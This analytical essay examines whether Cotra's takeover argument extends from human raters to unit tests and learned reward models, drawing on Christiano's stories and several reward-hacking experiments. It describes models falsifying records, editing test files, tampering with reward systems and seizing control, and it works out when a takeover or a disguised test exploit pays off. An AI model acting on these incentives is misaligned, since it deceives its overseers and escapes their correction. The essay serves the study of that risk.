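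People who worried about takeover also disagreed with each other about human feedback. In the LessWrong comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, the user habryka argued that experimental alignment research had mostly made models more capable. He leaned towards thinking that OpenAI's work on summaries had been bad for the world, though he wasn't confident. Cotra defended the general direction. She thought that having models point out dangers in each other's output could catch problems that plain human feedback would miss. Her claim that human feedback was contentious is therefore well supported.

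It is less clear what researchers had agreed about automated reward. Leike was worried about agents that learned everything they knew from a simple score. His main reason for optimism also applies to a language model that a company trains further on unit tests, because the model was first trained on a large part of the internet. He describes a theorem prover as a "pretty safe AI system" because a program can check every proof it produces, so in that example the automated check is a safeguard. A researcher thinking of the boat race could sincerely accept Cotra's statement about fully automated signals and still not worry much about unit tests.

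The agreement Cotra reports is about "fully" automated training, in which every reward is automated, while her own argument is about the human part of a mixed training run. She forecast that companies would use a mixture. The automated part of that mixture could well be dangerous, but in footnote 1 she neither argues that it is nor reports that others think so.

### A danger conceded in a footnote

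One objection is that conceding a danger in a footnote leaves it unanalysed. The safety measures Cotra examines in the *Appendices* mostly address human weaknesses. In one, Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while better-informed people grade its honesty. That is little use to a company whose test suite rewards code that passes the tests without doing its job. The company would want to know how a model finds gaps in a test suite, how to detect when it exploits them, and whether this behaviour spreads to other work.

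These questions were too hard to safely leave to others. Pan and colleagues tried to detect misbehaving agents by comparing them with an agent they trusted. They tested several detectors on five tasks and measured how often each one ranked a randomly chosen misbehaving agent as more suspicious than a good one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Cotra comes closest to the subject in an appendix on security holes. Alex might edit the log of its actions before people review it, or alter the evaluators' software so that a click on "thumbs down" stores a "thumbs up". Both attacks target computer systems, but in her examples those systems are used to collect human judgments. She also considers these attacks more speculative than exploiting human biases, partly because people would find them more alarming and punish them more severely.

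Cotra's focus on human judgment is defensible because she wanted to convince people who trusted human feedback. They already accepted that automated rewards could go wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from another list of misbehaving game agents. The list might even have reassured them, since human feedback was their answer to such agents. Conceding that human feedback improves on fully automated reward also helps her argument. If training with human feedback is still highly dangerous despite that improvement, then fully automated training must be highly dangerous too. She can reach that conclusion without analysing any automated rewards.

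This argument is enough to support the post's main claim, which concerns training that includes human feedback. But it only ranks the two methods by danger and leaves out how automated reward would lead to a takeover. The ranking also compares whole training programmes, and it can reverse on a particular task. For example, a program that checks formal proofs grades them better than a tired mathematician does.

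The defence also depends on what the audience accepted. Published work shows that researchers knew hand-written rewards could produce boats that go in circles and cars that never merge. But Cotra writes in the body of the post that there was "no consensus" about how to interpret such failures. People who feared a takeover took them as a warning, while people who didn't saw them as mostly harmless and easy to correct. People therefore still disagreed about whether training on automated rewards could produce a model that knowingly works against its designers, and Cotra couldn't rely on her readers' agreement on that point.

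## Rewards based on real-world outcomes

Training continues after Magma deploys Alex, and real-world outcomes begin to determine much more of its reward. In the lab, only the business-advice task rewarded Alex for real-world consequences. For the deployed copies, Cotra suggests in a footnote that Magma could use more human feedback, more automated signals and "more outcomes-based signals". Her examples of outcomes-based signals are the computing efficiency of the chips the copies design, the performance of the new models they train, whether experiments bear out their scientific hypotheses, and how much money they make for Magma per day.

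Some of these rewards require more human judgment than others. A test program can time a chip and accounting software can add up a day's income, so Magma could feed both numbers into training without human review. A hypothesis is harder to score because somebody has to decide whether the experiment was a fair test. Profit is a poor guide to whether any particular copy made a good decision, because hundreds of thousands of copies contribute to each day's total. Cotra doesn't say how Magma would divide the credit.

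### Losing sight of the work

The footnote only adds outcome signals to the others, but in the body of the post Cotra explains why they would come to dominate. Each copy can write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages in a few minutes. The copies also design better chips, earn money to buy more chips, and find ways to make themselves think more efficiently, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. Cotra compares the Magma researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022.

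In Cotra's example, people can no longer judge in isolation whether a factory in Tulsa, Oklahoma, should make more widgets this quarter. They can still see whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off, so the rewards that researchers send to the AI copies depend more and more on "crude high-level observations" of this kind. Christiano adds in a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI systems are likely to take over this work too. The staff would then know less about why a system is used in a particular way, as well as about its daily decisions.

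When staff see only the profit figure, a false figure gets the same reward as a true one. In the lab, a grader who reads a bad business plan can mark it down even if it predicts high profits. In deployment, nobody can follow the plan well enough to notice that it doesn't explain the profit. In Cotra's summary table, the sources of reward in deployment include "delivering good outcomes", arranging events or changing records to make outcomes seem good, threatening people into giving higher rewards, and editing the reward directly while preventing anyone from overwriting it later.

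Alex can also mislead people with accurate figures. Cotra imagines it making Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but more vulnerable to rare, very costly shortages, so the profits are real until a shortage happens.

False records alone don't amount to a takeover, and they are risky while people can still investigate and revise the reward. Alex can be sure of its reward only when nobody is able to correct it. Cotra argues that it could never get the maximum reward all the time under human control, because training only improves a model if better work earns more than worse work. She gives no formula, but her reasoning amounts to comparing expected rewards. An attempt to seize control pays when its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

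$$p>\frac{V_c-V_f}{V_s-V_f}$$

where $V_c$ is the reward Alex expects if it continues to work for people, $V_s$ is the reward after a successful takeover, and $V_f$ is the reward after a failed one. Suppose these are 80, 100 and 0. Alex should then try once its chance of success passes 80%. If Magma punishes failed attempts with a reward of −500, the threshold rises to 580/600, or about 97%. The penalty makes Alex wait for better odds, which is why Cotra expects punishing early warning signs to produce a more patient model. The odds also improve with time, since by then Alex would have written almost all of the datacenter's code and designed most of its hardware.

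Outcome metrics matter more to this part of the argument than to the lab phase, but a takeover could still increase Alex's reward without them. Suppose Magma refused to use profits and had staff rate each piece of work instead. The staff couldn't follow the work, so Alex could get higher ratings by being persuasive, and it could eventually get the highest ratings by controlling the raters. The essential premise is that people no longer understand the work. A busy company would plausibly fall back on profit figures. Cotra also expects a takeover if Alex cares about something other than reward. In that case, Alex's motive wouldn't come from the profit figures, though they might make its preparations harder to notice.

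### A person reading a number

Cotra still describes people as the source of reward after deployment, looking at how things are going and sending a signal to the datacenter. But a manager can discount a suspicious figure only if he has other sources of information. If he knows only the profit and enters a high reward whenever it rises, a line of code could replace him and Alex would receive the same rewards. As people lose their other sources, and their power to act on them, the metric in practice determines the reward.

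Alex's best plan depends on what it treats as reward, and Cotra considers three possibilities. If Alex cares about the number stored in Magma's datacenter, it could seize the building, edit the number and defend it. If it cares about certain people entering a positive number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about those people believing that it is doing well, it could control everything they see and show them impressive but invented logs of its work, or alter their beliefs directly with drugs or brain surgery. Only the first plan would make sense if a program computed the whole reward. Cotra concedes that "maximizing reward" has no exact meaning in deployment, but thinks any plausible version would be bad for humans.

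### Christiano's two stories

Measured results had been central to Paul Christiano's earlier accounts of AI failure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner can use trial and error to find out what makes Bob vote for Alice, but Bob can't use it to find out whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants, because he would need to understand why it might.

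Christiano expects people to use proxies for what they care about, and expects those proxies to stop reflecting it when optimized hard. In his scenario, profit measures how well companies serve consumers until the most profitable methods are mostly manipulation, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later, the fixes also become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them over to another trial-and-error process with its own easily measured target.

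Several of these measures are self-reports, such as how satisfied people are with their lives or how safe they feel. Christiano distinguishes goals with quick feedback from goals without it, largely regardless of whether a person or a machine produces the number. No system in this half of the story has to plan a coup. The second half concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. The choice of metric matters much less there, because these systems would score well on almost any training objective in order to gain influence. Cotra's deployed Alex belongs to both halves, since people reward it for profits and it can also plan to take control.

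Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes the measurements in far more detail. AI systems design factories, invest money and plan drone warfare. At first, people can train them to produce designs that look good to a human, but people soon stop understanding what the robots in the factories are doing and start to judge the systems by results. The results are good: the company pays its shareholders, the products sell, and the cities survive in war games.

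Then the systems begin to cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that everything seems fine. People fix these problems easily. They penalise fraud when they discover it, train on the corrected accounts, and check the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on a hundred others.

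These measures work for a long time, but machines come to build the cameras, the communications and the systems that check them. People can then no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Eventually the machines compromise or destroy the sensors, seize the datacenters, and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They kill or disempower anyone who might intervene.

The size of this final operation depends on what the systems are trying to satisfy. Christiano assumes that they generalise "correctly", meaning that they keep trying to make things look good to people who have every available sensor and may discover a fraud years later. Any surviving camera could expose the fraud, so the systems have to deal with all of them. Christiano notes that a system that cared only about the data going into its own training would need to seize only the machines it runs on, and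 failure would probably come earlier.

The story is deliberately pessimistic. Christiano puts it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of several dimensions, including how hard alignment is and how badly things turn out. He would find it much less frightening if AI progress were slower, because people would have more time to solve the problems. His argument depends on whether people can keep devising new checks as fast as the systems change what needs checking. The repairs in the story succeed for years, so early success with audits or cameras would not show that the danger had passed. This also makes the story hard to test before its last stage.

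### Judging the plan instead of the result

In April 2022, three months before Cotra's post, Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed supervising AI systems without relying on measured results where possible. They worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Their *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes a spectrum between systems that people build using understandable steps and supervise step by step, and systems that people train as a whole on their final results. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates the first approach. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, though they had not watched many similar telescopes succeed or fail.

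They apply the distinction to an AI that advises a business, which is close to one of Cotra's tasks. Under outcome-based training, developers reward decisions that led to good returns. Under process-based training, the model imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them. A compromise would let the supervisor approve several options and use a prediction of long-term results to choose among them.

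Ought gives two reasons to train systems on their process rather than their results. First, results come too late to train a system for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead. Second, a capable enough system trained on results will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score. The second worry also applies when people do the grading, since Stuhlmüller and Byun class a search engine trained on its users' ratings as outcome-based.

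If a supervisor marks a business plan before anyone carries it out, falsifying the accounts six months later can't raise the mark. But a bad plan can still earn a high mark by being persuasive, so the errors of human judgment that worry Cotra become more important. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope to limit those errors by dividing work into pieces small enough for people to understand and by giving the supervisor better tools. Whether that is possible for research as advanced as Alex's is probably the most important open question about their proposal.

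Judging each step of a model's work can also take detailed expert knowledge. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* gives the example of computer chip layout, where engineers can instead train a model by rewarding low power consumption and small area. Chip design is one of the jobs Cotra gives to the deployed copies, so Magma would be tempted to reward outcomes where its staff most needed to understand the process. Ought expected this pressure because training a whole system on a single metric can almost always improve its performance on that metric. In computer vision and language, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought a process-based system might reject changes that made it harder to understand, but admitted that this would be less stable than training on outcomes.

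### An experiment with maths problems

Later in 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They started with a 70-billion-parameter language model and measured two kinds of error. The *final-answer error* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. The *reasoning error*, which the paper calls trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems where the model's reasoning contained at least one mistake. People estimated this share by checking the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

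The process-based model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The outcome-based model saw only five worked examples, then generated 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer and repeated the process over several rounds. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions to each problem, and the simplest way to choose among them was to take the most common final answer.

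The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model. One learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the other learned from human labels marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The researchers could use these models to choose among finished solutions, and in some runs they used them to select the solutions or steps for further training.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
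|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Five examples, then the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
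| Human-written solutions, then the step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows contain the main comparison. Training on right answers alone produced correct answers almost as often as the other method, and needed only a few tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But about one in five of the correct answers it produced came with faulty reasoning. In one case, the model had to count the face masks a man uses in two days. It calculated six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get the correct total of 12.

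The size of the gap is uncertain. When the model's most common answer is chosen, the reasoning error for the outcome-based model ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both human raters had to find a mistake or one was enough. For the process-based model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The paper's introduction also overstates the contrast by giving 12.4% as the lowest reasoning error for any model trained directly on right answers. The error was 3.7% when the model had first learned to reason from human-written solutions, so outcome-based training did much less harm in that case.

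The outcome-trained reward model had also partly learned to judge the steps. Its predictions agreed with people's marks for the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognise correct steps was easier for the model than learning to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, manipulating users may be a good way to get high satisfaction ratings, so they expect outcome-based rewards to do less to encourage good behaviour there.

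The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that an accurate check of a result can miss faults in how a model reached it. It provides no evidence that a model will deceive anyone or seize control of its reward. The model had no accounts to falsify, and its mistake about the masks was plainly visible. Cleaner written reasoning wouldn't establish how the model reached its result because, as the researchers note, the written steps may not represent the computation inside the network.

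Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding outcomes is a long-term danger, citing Cotra for the possibility that an AI could take complete control of its feedback. Their argument is theoretical, and they say nobody had yet tested it empirically. If people evaluate each action separately, an action that changes users' preferences earns no extra reward when those users later give higher ratings, so training doesn't encourage it. Companies could instead keep improving their outcome measures and penalising tampering, as people do in Christiano's second story, but that works only for tampering they can detect.

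Later work added more support for the result on accuracy than for the argument about tampering. In the DeepMind experiment, the two reward models were almost equally good at choosing among solutions from the model trained on human-written solutions, with final-answer error rates of 14.8% and 14.1%. Lightman and colleagues later found a clear advantage for grading steps, but OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how broadly such results would apply outside maths.

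A January 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) notes that people now also call the idea MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". As the name suggests, training counts only the approval a model gets for its present step, while the supervisor may think about distant consequences before approving it. But the supervisor has to decide before those consequences arrive. If the owner of the delivery van waits for the month's fuel bill and then grades every edit to the route-planning program by the savings, he is grading the outcome rather than the steps, and a falsely low bill would raise all the grades.

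## Whether "human evaluator" can be read as "any fallible grader"

A false fuel bill could fool the owner of the delivery van, and code that recognises the test addresses could get past the unit tests. Cotra's explanation of how a model learns to deceive is about graders like the owner. Whether it also covers the tests depends on which of its steps need a person. There are five steps:

1. The grader makes systematic errors.
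2. The model understands the grader and its errors.
3. Exploiting the errors earns more reward than honesty.
4. Training reinforces whatever earns more.
5. In new situations the habit becomes an effort to control the reward itself.

Cotra doesn't number these steps herself, but she does separate the third from the fourth. She explains in a footnote that Alex is "incentivized" to play the training game if doing so would get more reward than behaving otherwise. She argues separately that training would actually produce that behaviour.

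### A unit test in place of the person

The first premise still holds. A tired reviewer may miss a bug one day and catch it the next, but a gap in a test suite is present on every run, and a model may encounter it thousands of times during training.

The best-documented faults are in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a fix must pass two groups of tests, one checking that it solves the problem and the other that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the tests were often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the problem, so a correct fix could fail. It created SWE-bench Verified to exclude such tasks.

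SWE-bench Verified removed only some of the faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some of those tests were too strict and others were vague or misleading.

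A test can encourage cheating by checking too little or by being too strict. Checking too little is the more obvious problem, because it lets bad work pass. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* says that human reviewers found tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents OpenAI used for the same job found them in 4.1%. Overly strict tests also matter because they fail honest work, which lowers the reward it can earn.

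Both audits examined benchmarks, which measure finished models, so they don't show how many faults there are in the tests that companies train on. But OpenAI had already tried to clean up one of these benchmarks before it was audited. Companies need far more tests for training, so they probably do not do much better with those.

The second premise means something different when the grader is a unit test. Cotra expects Alex to know its graders as an English student knows how a professor's politics affect the marks, or as a young lawyer knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. Understanding a unit test means knowing which inputs it uses and what it compares. This may be much easier to find out, because a model working in a software project can sometimes open the file that contains the tests. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark built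 around this situation, in which the model can store the answers to the test cases in its program or edit the test files.

Alex would also learn from more than its grades. Cotra expects it to read about machine learning, including its own design, and to do machine-learning research, which involves writing automated reward signals for similar models. A model that had never received a human rating could still learn from this reading and research.

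Exploiting a test doesn't require any of this knowledge, however. The boat that went in circles to collect points found its exploit by trial and error. A model that has this knowledge also knows it is going against the designers' wishes, and can look for similar opportunities elsewhere. The later part of Cotra's argument depends on the model knowing this.

The word "honesty" in the third premise fits software awkwardly. A function that returns stored answers makes no claim, so it is hardly lying. It does go against the intent of the person who asked for a route planner, and Cotra often writes in those terms, saying that Alex will "knowingly violate human intent" to increase its reward. With this wording, the premise still holds wherever a test has a gap and honest work sometimes fails.

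But the incentive to cheat can weaken as the model improves, because a model that solves every problem properly gains nothing by cheating on a sound test. In Cotra's examples the incentive grows, because a more capable model knows more truths that its graders don't want to hear. The nearest equivalent in software is a test that rejects correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer could pass it only by working out what it accepts and writing that instead.

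Tests can also miss cheating that produces a correct program. The Decoder reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. A copied fix works, so it passes the tests just as one devised by the model would.

The fourth premise survives intact, since the training algorithm receives a number and no information about who or what produced it. How far training moves the model towards an exploit depends partly on how strongly it holds the model to its starting point. With the usual penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, the best policy is

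$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for behaviour $y$. Suppose the only choice is between honest code and test-specific code, the reference model writes the second kind 1% of the time, and that kind earns 0.35 more on average. With $\beta=0.1$ the best policy writes it about 25% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$ about 92%. It makes no difference to the calculation whether the extra 0.35 comes from a gullible reviewer or a careless test.

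A familiar objection to Cotra also loses some of its force when the grader is a unit test. Some people had suggested to her that a network would more naturally learn honesty, because a dishonest one has to keep one set of beliefs and present another. She answers in the *Appendices* that the reward for dishonesty would be large enough to outweigh this. A network that passes a unit test with stored answers may not have this disadvantage at all, because it doesn't need a second set of beliefs. Stored answers are also often simpler than a real solution, so a preference for simplicity could favour the exploit.

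The fifth premise weakens the most. In Cotra's scenario, the model starts with small manipulations of people and ends by controlling them. A model trained only on tests might acquire a much narrower habit, such as looking for the test file, and would have no practice in telling people what they want to hear. To become dangerous in the way she describes, it would have to realise that people write the tests, can rewrite them and can delete a score afterwards. A model that knew as much as Alex would realise this, and would then have a reason to stop people from interfering even if no person had ever graded it. But going from passing a test to stopping people from changing it is a bigger step than going from flattering a grader to coercing one, and even the smaller step is something Cotra predicted rather than observed.

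### A model grader in place of the person

A model grader reads the work, as a person does, so clever wording can influence it. It can also have unintended systematic errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm these errors do as a model is optimized more strongly for the grader's score.

Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced the human evaluators with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the preferred one, and used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

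They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. To express how far either method had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the same measure of drift that appears in the usual training penalty. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

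$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the errors of the proxy pull it down later. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which the score peaks:

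$$d_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Beyond the peak, the proxy score continues to rise while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could be optimized further before the gold score declined. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that the original experiment yielded no explicit law for the amount of data.

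This supports the first premise, and it shows why the errors need to be systematic. Imagine a proxy that is simply the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores would favour lucky noise, but it would favour quality as well. On average, the share of the proxy's gain that was real would be

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

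where $X$ is the true score and $Z$ the noise. If the two vary equally, half the gain is real. More selection would therefore never lower the true score on average, yet the gold score did fall. Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers that were unlike anything the proxy had learned from. If the better answers in its training data tended to be longer, for instance, a proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

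The third premise holds only past the peak. Before then, an answer that scores higher on the proxy is usually better, and a developer who stops early may never see the reversal. The fourth premise holds throughout, because optimising against the proxy produces both the rise and the fall.

The experiment gives less support to the second premise. One would expect a model that understood its grader better to exploit it more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers from the start, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This comparison of two sizes doesn't settle the question, since Pan and colleagues found that larger models exploited some faulty rewards more. Neither language model understood its grader in Cotra's sense, either. Gao and colleagues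 say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their formulas may break down for models that are.

The experiment is also limited in what it can show about people. The gold model stands in for the humans but also defines what counts as a good answer, so in this setup the humans are never wrong. Gao and colleagues call the lack of a gap between people's labels and their real intentions the main limitation of their work, and mention the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Cotra's argument is largely about that gap. The experiment tests a different source of error, which helps the general reading because the learned grader had faults even with an infallible judge behind it. Optimisation exposed those faults, and they did not come from vanity or politics. Ngo also mentions blind spots in reward models.

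Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate proxy reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, from 2024, fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

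Developers can also replace a learned grader before its errors do much damage by training a new one on fresh human judgments. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final score, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining this way would weaken the first premise, but it relies on people to judge again.

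For Cotra's last premise, a model grader falls somewhere between a test and a person. A model trained against it may well learn to be persuasive, and because the grader learned from human writing, some of what persuades it will probably persuade humans too. If the model and the grader come from the same training, the model may even be able to predict the grader's verdict from its own reaction to the work. In a footnote, Cotra mentions the related idea of giving copies of Alex an incentive to expose each other's lies. She thinks such methods would need significant caution before anyone could be sure they worked.

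### Attacks on the machinery

The passages where Alex doesn't need to fool anyone support the general reading well. In one safety exercise in the *Appendices*, the staff give Alex an apparent opportunity to inject code into the evaluators' website that would change every score to the maximum, and they penalise Alex if it does so. Cotra doubts that such exercises can cover every case, because Alex may discover a hardware flaw that it can be fairly sure no engineer knows about, and which is therefore unlikely to be a trap. It could then use the flaw to edit its recorded reward.

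The website collects human ratings, but the same attack code would do the same thing if the server collected test results instead. A model that edits the test files in Lynch and Rosenfeld's benchmark is doing something very similar, because it also tampers with its grader rather than persuading it.

In one respect, Cotra's account makes attacks on machinery worse than flattery. If Alex tried such an attack only as an experiment, the false reward would immediately strengthen whatever tendency led to the attempt. People might later discover and penalise the attack, but she isn't confident that the penalty would undo this reinforcement. A test score can have the same effect, especially in a run where nobody looks at the work until the end of the week.

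Some of Cotra's general statements don't depend on the type of grader either. She writes that Alex would come to understand the physical process that "produces and records its reward signals", though she adds that this means above all the psychology of the people involved. She also argues that honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training never put Alex in a situation where it could tell that dishonesty would earn more. The author of a test suite would find this condition as hard to meet as a team of evaluators would. The boss who judges by sales figures also fits the general reading.

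These passages show only that Cotra could have made her argument about machine graders, not that she did. She regards attacks on the reward system as more speculative than exploiting people's biases.

### Flattery, politics and the Church

Cotra explains why graders would make mistakes by describing human weaknesses that a compiler does not have. Alex could try to seem kinder, more hardworking or more deserving of sympathy than it is, or express the political opinions its evaluators favour. It could also offer quick fixes, which people tend to like too much, or neglect rare disasters, which people tend to ignore.

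In one of her examples, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding or softening this than by saying it. In the *Appendices* she argues that better graders wouldn't solve the problem, because even the brightest scholars the Church could appoint would share its errors, and Alex would learn to mislead them.

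This example also applies to an automated grader if the grader contains its author's prejudices. If the Church wrote an answer key for questions about astronomy, a program using that key would mark the true answer wrong every time. The prejudices may even last longer than they would with a human grader, because the author won't be there to hear a good argument. The example doesn't apply to a program that compares predicted positions of the planets with observations, because its score doesn't depend on whether the theory offends the Church.

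The safety measures in Cotra's post and its *Appendices* support the literal reading more clearly. The table adds what each measure might look like for a run graded by unit tests.

| Measure | Cotra's version | A version for unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Better feedback | Hire more thoughtful, better-informed evaluators | Write better tests, and keep some hidden |
| Better instructions | Ask Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would | Tell the model not to write code for the tests |
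| Justifications | People judge Alex's reasons along with its actions | None, since a unit test doesn't read reasons |
| More varied training | Use graders with different knowledge and biases | Use tests by different authors |
| Adversarial training | Stage chances to cheat, and penalise cheating | Leave a deliberate hole in the tests, and penalise its use |
| Correcting past rewards | Replace the reward when people discover bad behaviour | The same, if anyone reads the code |

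Three of these measures try to get better judgment out of people, by choosing them more carefully, giving them more to go on or mixing their biases. Cotra's objections to all six come back to something that people don't know or would get wrong. With better evaluators, for example, Alex can still fool the best ones available. She doesn't discuss hidden tests, which many programmers would think of first. (Those may help less than one would hope. Lynch and Rosenfeld found that extra tests hidden from the model hardly improved their ability to detect cheating.)

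The literal reading therefore better captures what Cotra was describing, but it is too narrow a guide to which training methods carry the risk. Her first, third and fourth premises hold for a faulty test about as well as for a biased person. The last premise is harder to apply to tests, and close reading cannot establish how a model trained on them would generalise.

### Where proof is cheap

One remark in the *Appendices* helps to distinguish the grader's being human from its being fallible. Cotra was hopeful about making Alex justify its claims in maths and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are "unusually cheap and decisive", but much less hopeful about doing this in policy or economics, where the evidence is softer.

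The graders in both cases are people, with the same political leanings and the same weakness for charm. Those weaknesses matter less in maths because the evidence leaves them little room to affect the grade. Cotra evidently thought the danger depends on how easily a grader can go wrong, as the general reading would predict.

The remark is also a problem for anyone who uses the general reading to turn her post into a warning about all automated rewards. Maths is one of the easiest subjects to grade by program, and she expected the least trouble there. If a company trained a model only to produce formal proofs, with a program checking every step, her first premise would nearly fail. The model could exploit a bug in the checker or a wrongly stated theorem, but it couldn't get much reward by bluffing.

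Most programmatic checks are weaker than a proof. A proof that the route planner visits every address holds for any list of addresses, while fifty tests cover only the fifty lists tested. An answer checker in maths can pass faulty reasoning, as it did in DeepMind's experiment with grade-school problems. Cotra's optimism about maths applied to proofs and demonstrations that people can check, not to every program that returns a pass or a fail.

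### Adding a reviewer: an illustrative calculation

In practice, a company that knows its tests are faulty will also have someone look at the code, which changes the incentives. As an invented example, suppose a model can write an honest solution that passes the tests 60% of the time or a test-specific one that passes 95% of the time. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. With tests alone, the average reward is 0.95 for the test-specific solution and 0.60 for the honest one. Disguising the test-specific solution would not increase its reward, since a list of stored answers labeled "answers to the tests" would earn just as much.

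Now a reviewer reads each solution. He never accuses an honest one, but he recognises a test-specific one with probability $p$ and replaces its score with −1. The expected reward for the test-specific solution becomes

$$0.95(1-p)-p=0.95-1.95p$$

This is more than 0.60 only if $p$ is below $0.35/1.95$, or about 0.18. Suppose the reviewer spots an obvious exploit half the time and a well-disguised one 10% of the time:

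| Solution | Expected reward, tests alone | Expected reward, tests and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Test-specific, obvious | 0.95 | −0.025 |
| Test-specific, disguised | 0.95 | 0.755 |

Adding the reviewer is an improvement, because it makes the obvious exploit less rewarding than honest work. But it also raises the value of disguising the exploit from zero to 0.78. The model now gains by exploiting the flawed test and hiding this from the fallible reviewer. That is the incentive Cotra describes, and it exists even if the tests supply nearly all of the model's reward. The same would be true if the reviewer were an AI model.

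A harsher penalty doesn't remove the incentive. If the reviewer gives −10, the exploit earns more than honest work only when $p$ is below about 0.03, but each percentage point by which the model lowers its chance of discovery then adds more than five times as much expected reward as it did at −1. False accusations strengthen the incentive. If the reviewer wrongly penalises 5% of honest solutions at the original −1, honest work earns only 0.52 and the threshold rises to about 0.22.

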